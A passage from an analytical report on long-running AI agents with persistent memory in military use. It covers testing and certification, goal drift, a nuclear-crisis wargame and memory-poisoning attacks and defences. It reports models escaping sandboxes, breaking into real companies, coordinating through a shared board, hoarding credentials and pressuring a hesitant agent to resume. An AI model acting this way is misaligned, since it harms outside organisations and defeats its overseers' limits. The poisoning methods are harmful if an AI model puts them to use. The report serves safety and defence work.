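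The benchmark provides evidence about the effects of pressure rather than task length, because every run ended within 50 steps and no agent had long-term memory. Li and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as real-world rates of misconduct. The scenarios were deliberately designed to trap agents, and no person checked the judges' scores.

### The incidents disclosed in July 2026

Several incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 involved much longer runs, though some had happened months earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

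In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them publicly. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together bypassed a security check.

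OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs. It paused access to the model, trained it to retain them better, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. The model then kept to its instructions for longer. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the following weeks.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed a more serious incident. During tests of hacking ability, its models escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on it. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to measure what they could do.

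OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) suggests that tasks with no evident solution played a large part in the incident. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the break-in. Most of the agents already had the right answer to their task but kept going because they wrongly thought the scoring also checked how they had found it.

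Persistent memory contributed in a way nobody had planned. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they occasionally left notes in a shared system, usually as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes and began using the system as a message board, so one agent could continue where another had stopped. OpenAI erased the board in early July when it rebuilt the system for security reasons, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

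Some agents then stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is similar to the supply agent hoarding trucks. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't attack an outside company and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed. But other agents read the board and refused to take part.

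In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. This is more reassuring for ordinary users than for military buyers, who may want agents that carry out offensive cyber operations with few refusals and so may choose conditions closer to OpenAI's test than to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The company later found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others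 as severe.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. After further tests, it took a harsher view and identified biased reasoning and recklessness as problems. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the run, the copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. In other tests, researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, but Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.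 When they restarted the research model from earlier points in its run, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

The fresh-copy test is the best evidence here that a long history can distort an agent's judgement. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and by then the transcript held many earlier steps that made sense only if the agent was allowed to attack the target. Something similar could happen to an intelligence-analysis agent that has spent a month building the case that a convoy is hostile. To check for this, its supervisor could give a new agent the latest images, but not the case file, and compare the two agents' answers.

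Opus 4.7 committed no violations in Li and colleagues' 80 short runs, but it attacked a real company in all four runs of this incident. The situations differed because the hacking exercise told the model to attack something and didn't say which systems were off limits. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Even so, its clean record on short tasks was a poor predictor of its behaviour on a long one.

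Configuration mistakes can't explain every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions.

Impossible or blocked tasks recur in these incidents, though none was a controlled experiment on task length. Such tasks are common in war. For example, a vehicle might have orders to find a submarine that has already left the area. OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is impossible. A vehicle that is out of contact can't ask, so before it leaves, someone must decide when it should stop.

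### Crises played over many turns

The agents in these incidents faced blocked access and missing answers, but in a crisis an agent would also face an opponent that reacts to it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Small random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was an accident.

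Each model had a memory of its opponent's earlier conduct. Recent turns counted most, but major betrayals stayed prominent no matter how old they were. The models used this memory to assess the other side's credibility, and their predictions were often accurate.

Those predictions did not hold when games had a deadline. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. When it knew which turn the game would end on, it won six of eight. On a scale where 450 marks the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 marks all-out nuclear war, its median peak rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one.

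In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear strike, which the game's accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini's memory was accurate, but it only covered how GPT-5.2 behaved when there was still time left. An agent with months of notes on an enemy commander could make the same mistake at the end of a ceasefire.

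Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games and that no model ever chose any of the eight concession options. These results are partly due to the rules. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. A player who conceded therefore lost ground and got no credit for saving lives or avoiding a war.

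The study also had no human players, though Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Every model in Payne's games had the memory, so the results can't show whether it made them more or less dangerous.

Such a game can show that a behaviour is possible and that a small change in the situation can produce it. GPT-5.2's change in behaviour is useful evidence of this, although the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. A game can't show how often a fielded system would do the same, because that system would have different instructions, narrower powers and people reviewing its advice. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic danger is that military staff rely on an agent's confident assessment of an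 opponent who has shown restraint in the past but may not do so under a deadline.

### Evidence that agents are getting more reliable

The best evidence on the other side is the growth in time horizons. If an agent has a constant chance of a fatal error in each minute of work, a doubling of its 50% horizon means this chance has halved. On this simple model, the rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 means fatal errors became about 200 times rarer. The true figure depends on the shape of the success curve, but p is clearly much closer to 1 now than it was in 2023.

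Agents have also become better at sticking to a goal, as Menon and colleagues found when they repeated the drift experiment. OpenAI's retraining suggests that agents can quickly get better at remembering instructions on long runs once a developer works on it.

Progress on rule-breaking is less even. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high for a weapon or a military network. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better against a real target.

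*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, records 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. A headquarters can arrange such monitoring, but people might not be able to read a submerged vehicle's log until it returns.

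Menon and colleagues warn that an agent that resists drift may also resist correction. The brigade's supply agent should ignore the armoured battalion's complaints, but obey if the brigade commander decides that the tanks need the hospital's fuel more. Both messages reach the agent as text, and it has to work out which one is an order.

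## Can tests vouch for an agent whose memory keeps changing?

Short tests can miss how an agent behaves on a long job. An agent that keeps notes may also behave differently in June than it did when military testers approved it in March, even if nobody has changed its software.

### From a test result to a decision

Richard and colleagues distinguish between testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system, which people often confuse. Testing produces data about how the system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against criteria. Someone, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement against military need, cost and schedule.

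To support the decision, testers can build an assurance case, which is a claim, evidence, and an argument that links them. Suppose an army is buying trucks. The claim is that a truck going 60 km/h on a wet road stops within 40 metres. The evidence is thirty measured stops by two trucks on a test track. The argument is that the other trucks have the same brakes and that the track is about as slippery as the roads. If the factory later switches to a cheaper brake pad, the army still needs the claim to be true and the test results are still accurate, but those results no longer support the claim because the new trucks have different brakes. Richard and colleagues worry most about this kind of failure, because the paperwork looks complete.

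They take the structure from *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a 2016 report by Tate, Grier and colleagues for the US Air Force's research laboratory. Tate and colleagues compare approval to a driving licence, which covers certain vehicles for certain purposes and doesn't prove that the driver will never crash. A reconnaissance drone might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground. Later it might get one for strong winds or for obstacles, but not for both together. A licence for general use would come last. Tate and colleagues warn that for systems that learn, there may be no "end of test phase".

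An agent with persistent memory changes as it does its job. A truck's brakes also wear with use, but mechanics know how to measure that wear, and the brakes otherwise stay the same until someone changes them.

### What the US rules cover

US policy already provides for systems that change. The main directive on autonomous weapons dates from January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, reprints it with notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The directive requires more testing if a weapon changes after its initial operational testing, including tests of any new "operating state". Senior officials must also approve a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved before.

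A memory full of new notes could arguably count as a new operating state, but testers would first have to notice the change. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and covers only weapon systems, so it doesn't apply to an agent that drafts campaign plans or tracks ships on a map.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI-enabled systems more broadly. It requires test organisations to help monitor a system after fielding, detect drift in its input data, and make it possible to restore an earlier version if problems appear. As issued in December 2024, however, the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes language models, until procedures for testing it mature.

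Extending the manual to language models wouldn't be enough. Its monitoring plan covers "changes to design or environment", and a change to an agent's notes is neither. Rolling back the software would leave the notes in place unless someone also restored an old copy of them, and then the agent would lose everything it had learned since. The department's testing office acknowledges in the undated *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools for assessing AI are "still emerging".

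### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

To find out where existing methods fail, Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems and extracted 240 practices. A practice counted if the source made clear what testers examine, when, and against what criterion. The team then examined each practice for assumptions about the system under test and identified eight.

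They compared these eight assumptions with seven properties of agents: persistent memory, flexible objectives, a growing set of connected tools, open-ended actions, active search for information, variation that builds up from step to step, and delegation to other agents. They concluded that these properties weaken all eight.

| What testers assume | What weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| The system's possible behaviour has known limits | The agent puts together new actions as it works |
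| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and systems stays fixed | The set can grow after testing |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Early differences affect every later step, and memory can link runs |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a declared change |
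| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Parts that work alone behave predictably together | Agents send each other free-form text and may share memory |
| An operator can follow the system and step in | The agent changes, works fast and delegates |

Richard and colleagues didn't assess ways to restore the last assumption, because that takes research on human operators that their documents don't contain.

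The team reached their conclusion by reasoning about agents and test methods. They ran no experiments, so the study can't show how far any assumption fails in practice, and some may fail only slightly. The documents are all public and come mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems, and official frameworks leave out much of what experienced testers do. The team also held a dozen interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, but chose the interviewees through personal contacts. The study is good evidence of a gap in published methods, but weaker evidence of a gap in what armed forces can do.

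### Are repeated runs independent?

Testers measure reliability by running a system many times, and the usual statistics assume that one run doesn't affect the next. Even without lasting memory, an agent can take a different path each time it starts the same job. In one of the study's scenarios, two staffs give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans, though neither has made a mistake. Testers can account for this variation by measuring the spread of results, as long as the runs are independent.

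Memory can connect them. If testers leave the notes in place, a wrong conclusion in run 3 may influence runs 4 to 100. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of n runs, and any two runs have a correlation of ρ. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the success rate, is then

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 independent runs, the standard error of its success rate is 3 percentage points. If the correlation between runs is only 0.1, the standard error rises to about 10 points, the same as for about nine independent runs. A tester who used the formula for independent runs would then be far too confident in the result.

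Wiping the memory before each run makes the runs independent again, but the result then describes a newly deployed agent with no accumulated memory. Richard and colleagues suggest a better method. They fix the starting memory along with the model, settings and tools, and repeat the task from there. The result holds only for that starting memory, so to learn about the agent in service, testers would have to repeat the test with other memories, such as a week's notes, three months' notes, and notes that contain a serious mistake.

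### An unchanged system on a changed ship

Armed forces normally keep test evidence current by freezing the software, recording its version, and testing again after a declared change. A naval scenario in the study best illustrates how memory defeats this practice. An agent maintains a shared picture of the ships, aircraft and submarines around a task group. It combines radar, sonar, airborne surveillance and allied reports, asks particular platforms for more data when it finds a gap, and carries the picture from one watch to the next. The dates and vessels below are invented.

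Testers approve version 4.2 of the agent in port, when its memory is nearly empty. On day 9 at sea, radar picks up a small vessel moving slowly through a strait. The agent infers from its speed and course that the vessel is a fishing boat, and stores that label in its memory.

When the watch changes, the relieving officer inherits a picture that labels the fishing boat the same way as a tanker that a helicopter crew identified by sight. The agent hasn't recorded that the first label is an inference and the second an observation, so the officer can't tell which entries need checking.

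The agent also decides where the picture has gaps. It now counts the strait as covered and asks the surveillance aircraft to look elsewhere, so its guess is less likely to be corrected. This also makes the agent harder to test. If testers vary the traffic in the strait, the agent may consult different sources each time, and they can't easily tell whether the traffic or the choice of sources changed its response.

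By day 30 the agent has labelled a dozen slow vessels as fishing boats, and it uses those labels as grounds for giving the same label to the thirteenth, which is laying mines. The ship's records still correctly show the approved version, 4.2, and nothing has triggered a new test.

The navy could freeze the memory in its tested state, but each new watch would then start without the picture built by the last one, which the navy bought the agent to carry forward. A milder remedy is to label every entry as observed or inferred and record its source and time. The software has to do this when it writes the entry, and Richard and colleagues report that deployed systems seldom record such information. Labels would help officers judge the picture and testers trace mistakes, but the agent's behaviour would still change as its notes accumulated.

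Human officers also pass on guesses as facts, and no navy recertifies them after every watch. But navies know from long experience what mistakes tired officers make, and a relieving officer can question the one leaving. Nobody has comparable experience with agents. A single agent may also supply the picture for every ship in the group, so one wrong inference would reach all of them.

### Judging an agent whose priorities move

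A tester can't judge how well an agent did without knowing what it was supposed to achieve. In another scenario in the study, an agent coordinates between levels of command and reorders priorities as a campaign develops. The agent is doing its job if new intelligence justifies the change, but it has drifted if it has misread the commander's intent. The new list could be the same in both cases, and units further down receive new tasks either way.

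Researchers have measured goal drift in experiments by fixing the right answer beforehand, but a real campaign has no predetermined answer to compare against. Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures of drift but no accepted standard.

They attribute unstable objectives mainly to an agent's flexibility and its open-ended choice of actions. Memory makes the cause harder to find. An agent that retains its planning history may change priorities because of an option it wrote down three weeks ago, and an officer who reads only today's reports won't see why. Testers could replay the decision without the new intelligence report. If the agent still reorders its priorities, the report probably wasn't the reason.

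### Claims narrow enough to support

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe to use in a headquarters". They think the methods, if they mature, may be able to support four narrower kinds of claim.

One option is to vouch for an agent only within a bounded mission. Developers of self-driving cars already specify the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, and test it within those limits. A navy could likewise approve an agent to keep track of surface ships in peacetime and forbid it from advising on targets. Such limits are harder to set for war than for traffic, because an enemy will deliberately create conditions that nobody listed.

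Testers can also judge the whole sequence of an agent's actions. In a fourth scenario, about allocating forces, an agent proposes two unit transfers. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test might treat both as "unit reassignment" and check only one. A review of each step in context would catch the dangerous transfer, even if the agent's final summary looked sensible.

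Long sequences take people a long time to read, so testers may use another language model as a judge. In research that Richard and colleagues collected, judges changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the scoring instructions without changing the meaning. In another experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using such judges to explore and sort results, but advise against relying on them for certification.

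Enforced limits are the most promising option for an agent with a changing memory. A separate program checks each tool call before the call runs, using a rule such as "no screening unit moves in the 24 hours before an attack without the commander's approval." If the agent can't alter the program or the data it relies on, the rule holds whatever the agent has written in its notes. But engineers must be able to state the rule precisely. A program can easily enforce "don't reassign this unit", but enforcing "protect the main attack" requires the kind of judgement that the agent was meant to supply.

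The checking program needs tests of its own. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787, whose developers took a test for misaligned packets of transponder data and built it into the aircraft's software to help it recover from them. The developers set no standard for the recovery routine and didn't monitor it in testing. As a result, they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

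The last kind of claim is about measured variation between runs. Testers might show that an agent's plans differ only within a stated range when it starts from the same information. An average success rate isn't enough to show this, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time could fail half the time in one situation that makes up a tenth of the test. Variation can also be larger than an apparent improvement. In one analysis that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than the ordinary differences between runs.

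### Collecting evidence after fielding

Testers can simulate three months at sea, but they can't know in advance what an agent's notes will contain by the end of a real deployment, because that will depend on the weather, the crew and the enemy. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from service, and officials have to keep renewing their approval. Richard and colleagues want each approval to specify when its evidence expires and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, slides prepared for the Pentagon's developmental testing office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) also advise against treating testing as a single event.

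Testers can gather this evidence by keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the agent with the memory it had when they approved it. From time to time, they give the twin and the agent in service the same live data. In the naval example, the twin might label the thirteenth slow vessel "unknown" while the agent at sea labels it "fishing boat". Since the two differ only in memory, large and repeated differences in their output are probably due to the notes.

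The notes may still be right, because the agent may have learned something true about local shipping, which is what the navy wanted from it. Testers can narrow down the cause by removing the earlier fishing-boat entries, rerunning the case, and comparing the results with those of an agent that has no memory. An officer or an aircraft still has to identify the vessel.

The twin also helps catch slow changes that automatic monitors can miss. Many monitors compare an agent's behaviour with a recent average and raise an alarm when it jumps. If the behaviour changes slowly, the average moves with it and no alarm sounds. Because the twin never changes, comparing the agent with it still shows how much the behaviour has changed in total.

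Once testers find a false entry, they have to correct everything that came from it. Deleting the label from day 9 doesn't remove a later summary that describes the strait as a fishing ground, or the copies the agent has already sent to other ships. Researchers have proposed systems that record which entries depend on others and repair them together, but Richard and colleagues note that harm can accumulate before every copy receives the correction.

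They name calibration as a main unsolved problem, since nobody knows how large a change in behaviour should prompt a new test, a return to an earlier state, or withdrawal from service. Many of the methods they recommend exist only in preprints, and nobody has validated them in command and control. People must also collect and judge the continuous evidence. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That office doesn't run tests, but the vacancies suggest that supervision after fielding may be short of staff too.

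### Lessons from medical devices and aviation

Civilian regulators have dealt with parts of this problem. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a change control plan, which sets out a limited range of future modifications and how the maker will test them. If the regulator accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Richard and colleagues suggest pre-authorising changes to military agents too. A navy might let its agent freely add notes about faulty sensors, but require an officer to review any note about which vessels are hostile.

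The comparison is imperfect because a device maker decides when to make a change and can test it first. An agent may write hundreds of notes a day as it works. Software would have to sort the harmless ones from those that need review, and a mistake could let a dangerous note through.

Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design, and significant changes to it need further approval. That system suits brakes and engines better than it suits an agent's memory, which keeps changing. Pilot licensing is a closer match because pilots also learn from every flight. A licence limits which aircraft a pilot may fly, and airline pilots return regularly to a simulator for checks. Tate and colleagues likewise recommended periodic recertification for machines that learn.

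Regular checks work for pilots partly because their skills usually fade over months. An agent can store a false entry and act on it a minute later, so a check every six months could leave that entry in use for most of that time. Richard and colleagues suggest reopening approval whenever an agent's behaviour changes, but someone must still decide how much change is too much.

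## How can an enemy exploit an agent's memory?

An agent's memory can contain false entries by mistake, such as a wrong label for a slow boat, or because an enemy planted them. The best-known attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in an email or web page and the agent treats it as an instruction. The effect of an ordinary injection usually ends with the session, because the next session starts with an empty context window. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets false or hostile content into the agent's stored memory, where it can affect later tasks.

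*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that a user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference might leak every later invoice too.

A poisoned entry has to pass three stages. Let w be the chance that the agent stores it, r the chance that a later task retrieves it, and u the chance that the agent then acts on it. If k later tasks are independent of each other, the chance that the entry affects at least one of them is

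P = w × (1 − (1 − ru)^k)

Suppose w and r are both 50% and u is 30%. The attack then has a 7.5% chance of affecting the next task and a 48% chance of affecting at least one of the next 20. The 48% holds only if tasks are independent. In practice, a search that misses the entry once may keep missing it, but the attacker still gains from every extra week that the entry stays in memory.

### A planted report about a bridge

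In an invented case, a division is defending a river line. Its intelligence, logistics and planning agents share one memory store.

On day 3, the intelligence agent reads a batch of local documents. The enemy wrote one of them, which looks like an ordinary inspection report and gives the eastern bridge a weight limit far too low for a tank. The report contains no instructions. The agent stores the limit as a fact about the bridge.

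On day 10 the agent summarises what it knows about the crossings. Army engineers have surveyed the other four bridges, but the summary lists all five limits without mentioning that nobody surveyed the eastern one. A week later the logistics agent, which never saw the report, sends its heavy trucks west and notes that the eastern bridge is unsuitable for them. The store now holds three entries that agree, all based on the same false report.

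On day 30 the commander asks where the division can spare troops. The planning agent retrieves the three entries and recommends moving an anti-tank company away from the eastern bridge. An officer who checks the recommendation finds plenty of support for it.

The enemy needed no contact with the agents after day 3. But it had to get its report into the batch and guess that the bridge would matter later, and one visit by an engineer would have exposed the lie.

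### How often poisoning works

In early experiments, the attacker could write directly to the memory store (AgentPoison, 2024) or talk to the agent as a user (MINJA, 2025). Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, considered both kinds of access unrealistic and let their attacker send only emails and calendar invitations. Across 16 scenarios, five memory systems and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the poisoned messages, and the attacks changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time.

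*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controls a single document that a user shares with an assistant. When the planted memory was meant to change the agent's later actions, GPT-5.5 stored it in 91.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. A separate model that picked out relevant memories chose the planted one at least 94% of the time for related tasks, but at most 18% of the time for unrelated ones. The full attack succeeded in between 3% and 66% of related tasks, depending on the model. An enemy who can guess what a staff will work on next month therefore has a large advantage.

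How easily an agent's memory can be poisoned depends on its scaffolding as well as its model. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model. Hermes saves more of what it reads and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. Multiplying the rate at which each type of attack was stored by the rate at which it later succeeded gives an average of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The features that made Hermes easier to poison are also meant to make it better at long tasks.

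Yang and colleagues tracked a single poisoned tool result through five memory systems. It affected 8% to 21% of later tasks of the same kind. After another model refined the poisoned text against each memory system, it affected 9% to 46%. In all five systems, the poison also spread to entries that the agent later wrote or rewrote, much as the bridge limit did.

A full memory gave some protection. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the refined attack affected at most about 5% of later tasks, because the poisoned entry competed with more entries in each search. In one system, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs. The harmless conversations also had little to do with the tasks. A false report about a bridge that nobody else has described would face less competition, even in a full memory.

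These experiments used office tasks and chat assistants, so the percentages don't apply to a military headquarters, but the experiments show that an outsider with no access to the memory store can change what an agent does in a later session.

### Defences and their price

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they act when the agent writes a memory, when it retrieves one, or just before a memory affects an action.

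Screening what an agent writes to its memory works best against text that looks like an attack. Dash and colleagues tested four filters built to detect prompt injection. The best caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience. *MemPoison* (2026) includes attacks that spread a falsehood over several records. Each record is plausible by itself, so a filter that checks one at a time could easily miss the attack.

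Plain false statements are even harder to filter out. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added false statements to a memory system that Karunanidhi helps to build. When they made up 1.2% of the store, the system's accuracy on questions about its memories had fallen from 85% to 30%. Its four-stage filter rejected none of the 360 false statements, though it caught 83% of prompt injections in a separate test. A filter would need to know a bridge's actual limit to reject a false one.

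Torres and colleagues had a language model judge each new memory on its source, its likely usefulness and the harm it could do, and then check memories again on retrieval. The strictest version reduced the attack success rate to below 12% on average with three of the models and to 20% with the fourth. It had little effect on how well the agents did their ordinary work. But they tested the defence only against attackers who didn't know about it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that one set of hardened instructions cut how often the model Kimi K2.6 stored false memories from 95% to 6%. When the attacker adapted to the new instructions, the rate rose to 65%.

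Another approach is to rank memories from untrusted sources lower during retrieval. Karunanidhi's system adds a measure of trust to its measure of how closely a memory matches the question. In simplified form, with s for the match (from 0 to 1) and v equal to 1 for an untrusted memory and 0 for a trusted one, the stronger setting gives

score = 0.45s − 0.245v

An untrusted memory therefore outranks a trusted one only if its match score is more than 0.54 higher, over half the scale. This setting raised accuracy under attack from 32% to 70% when most of the untrusted content was harmless. But accuracy fell to 4% when the true answers also came from untrusted sources, because the ranking shut out both true and false memories. Intelligence staffs often have to get true answers from untrusted sources, such as prisoners, intercepted calls and posts by strangers.

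*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested the third approach, a check before the agent acts. Six models worked as a back-office assistant for 60 sessions, with 150 planted items per model. In one condition, labels showed the model whether each memory came from the user or an outside document. In another, the software also enforced the labels, so the agent couldn't pay an invoice using an outside document's account number until the user confirmed it.

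| Model | Attacks that worked, no defence | With labels only | With enforced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models but had little effect on Llama. Enforcement worked for all six, although the planted texts were simple and not designed to get around it. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half, Llama's figure rose to 15%.

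When no attacker was present, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the agents completed correctly without involving the user from 89–100% to 86%, because the agents had to ask about each genuine fact that came from outside. That is a small burden in an office, where the user can phone the supplier, but a commander can't confirm the limit of a distant bridge without sending someone to look at it.

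Enforcement also protects actions better than advice. Motwani's software asked for confirmation before a payment but not before a draft. When only untrusted memories were available, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never used them to act, but it used them in 74 of 156 drafts. The recommendation about the anti-tank company is like one of these drafts. No rule would stop it, because the agent only advises and the commander gives the order.

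### What is different in war

Armies face opponents who practise deception and can control much of what an agent observes, which goes beyond the fraud that businesses face. An offensive cyber agent, such as the one the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE, would read material on a network the enemy runs. An enemy can also deceive radar and cameras by choosing what to put in front of them.

An enemy can even mislead an agent without planting anything false. In the earlier example, an agent watches a quiet sector where a certain radar pattern raises the chance of an ambush from 2% to about 20%. If the enemy drove trucks around on roughly one quiet night in four, the pattern would often appear without an ambush. An agent that learns from its records would then put the chance of an ambush at only 4% when it saw the pattern, and the enemy could attack with less risk of an alarm. Every entry in the agent's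 memory would be accurate, so source labels and filters would not expose the deception. A longer record might help by showing that the truck movements had started only recently.

Enemies also capture machines. An undersea vehicle that works alone for weeks has to carry its notes, which might show where it has searched, what it was looking for and which of its sensors give false readings. Engineers can encrypt the notes, but a vehicle that reads them without outside help must also carry the key. Hardware that erases the key when someone opens the case would help, as long as it does so before the enemy can copy the key. Notes in plain language, which make it easy for an officer to take over an agent, are just as easy for an enemy to learn from. They could also show the enemy which of its deceptions had worked, which it would usually have to guess.

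A captured machine can also send false memory entries to the rest of its group. *Forget to Improve* (2026) describes agents that run on small on-board computers and share what they learn. Labeling entries with their source cut poisoning between agents from 64% to 3%, but attackers who forged the source regained some of their success. An enemy with a captured vehicle might not need to forge anything, because the vehicle's keys would mark its messages as friendly until someone noticed the loss and revoked the keys.

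An agent can also expose classified information by combining it. Armed forces divide secrets into compartments so that one leak doesn't reveal everything. Suppose one compartment holds a submarine's sailing date and another holds the schedule for clearing mines from a strait. An agent with access to both might write a note that the strait must be clear by the 14th. That note points to the submarine's route, which neither compartment revealed alone. If the note inherits the restrictions of both sources, few officers can read it, and as the agent combines more facts, the staff who work with it may lose access to much of its memory. If it doesn't, the secret leaks to people who aren't cleared for both compartments. Even a recommendation to keep other ships out of the strait that week hints at the submarine's movements.

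An enemy with a stolen account might be able to extract memories by questioning the agent, without copying the store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) covers attacks that draw out private memories by adapting each question to earlier answers, and others that test whether the memory contains a particular item. An enemy that already suspects a date could use the second kind to confirm it.

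### Advice from the cyber agencies

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), six cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn that content from memory and tools greatly expands the ways to attack an agent. They add that these systems are an attractive target because they bring so much sensitive information together, and that one compromised agent can spread false information through a group of agents. The US National Security Agency, one of the six, announced the guidance on 30 April (NSA, 2026).

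The agencies recommend separating high-risk agents, monitoring how agents use their memory, and keeping earlier versions to return to. They also advise checking the critical parts of an agent's output against several sources. For the bridge, that check would work only if the officer counted independent reports rather than entries, because the three entries in the store would look like three sources.

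Their broadest advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" until security practices and standards mature. The guidance is for government and industry in general and isn't binding. The National Security Agency is part of the Department of War, whose January AI strategy had already called for agents to help with campaign planning and the kill chain through the Agent Network project. Those tasks are hard to describe as low-risk.

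### Human staffs are deceived too

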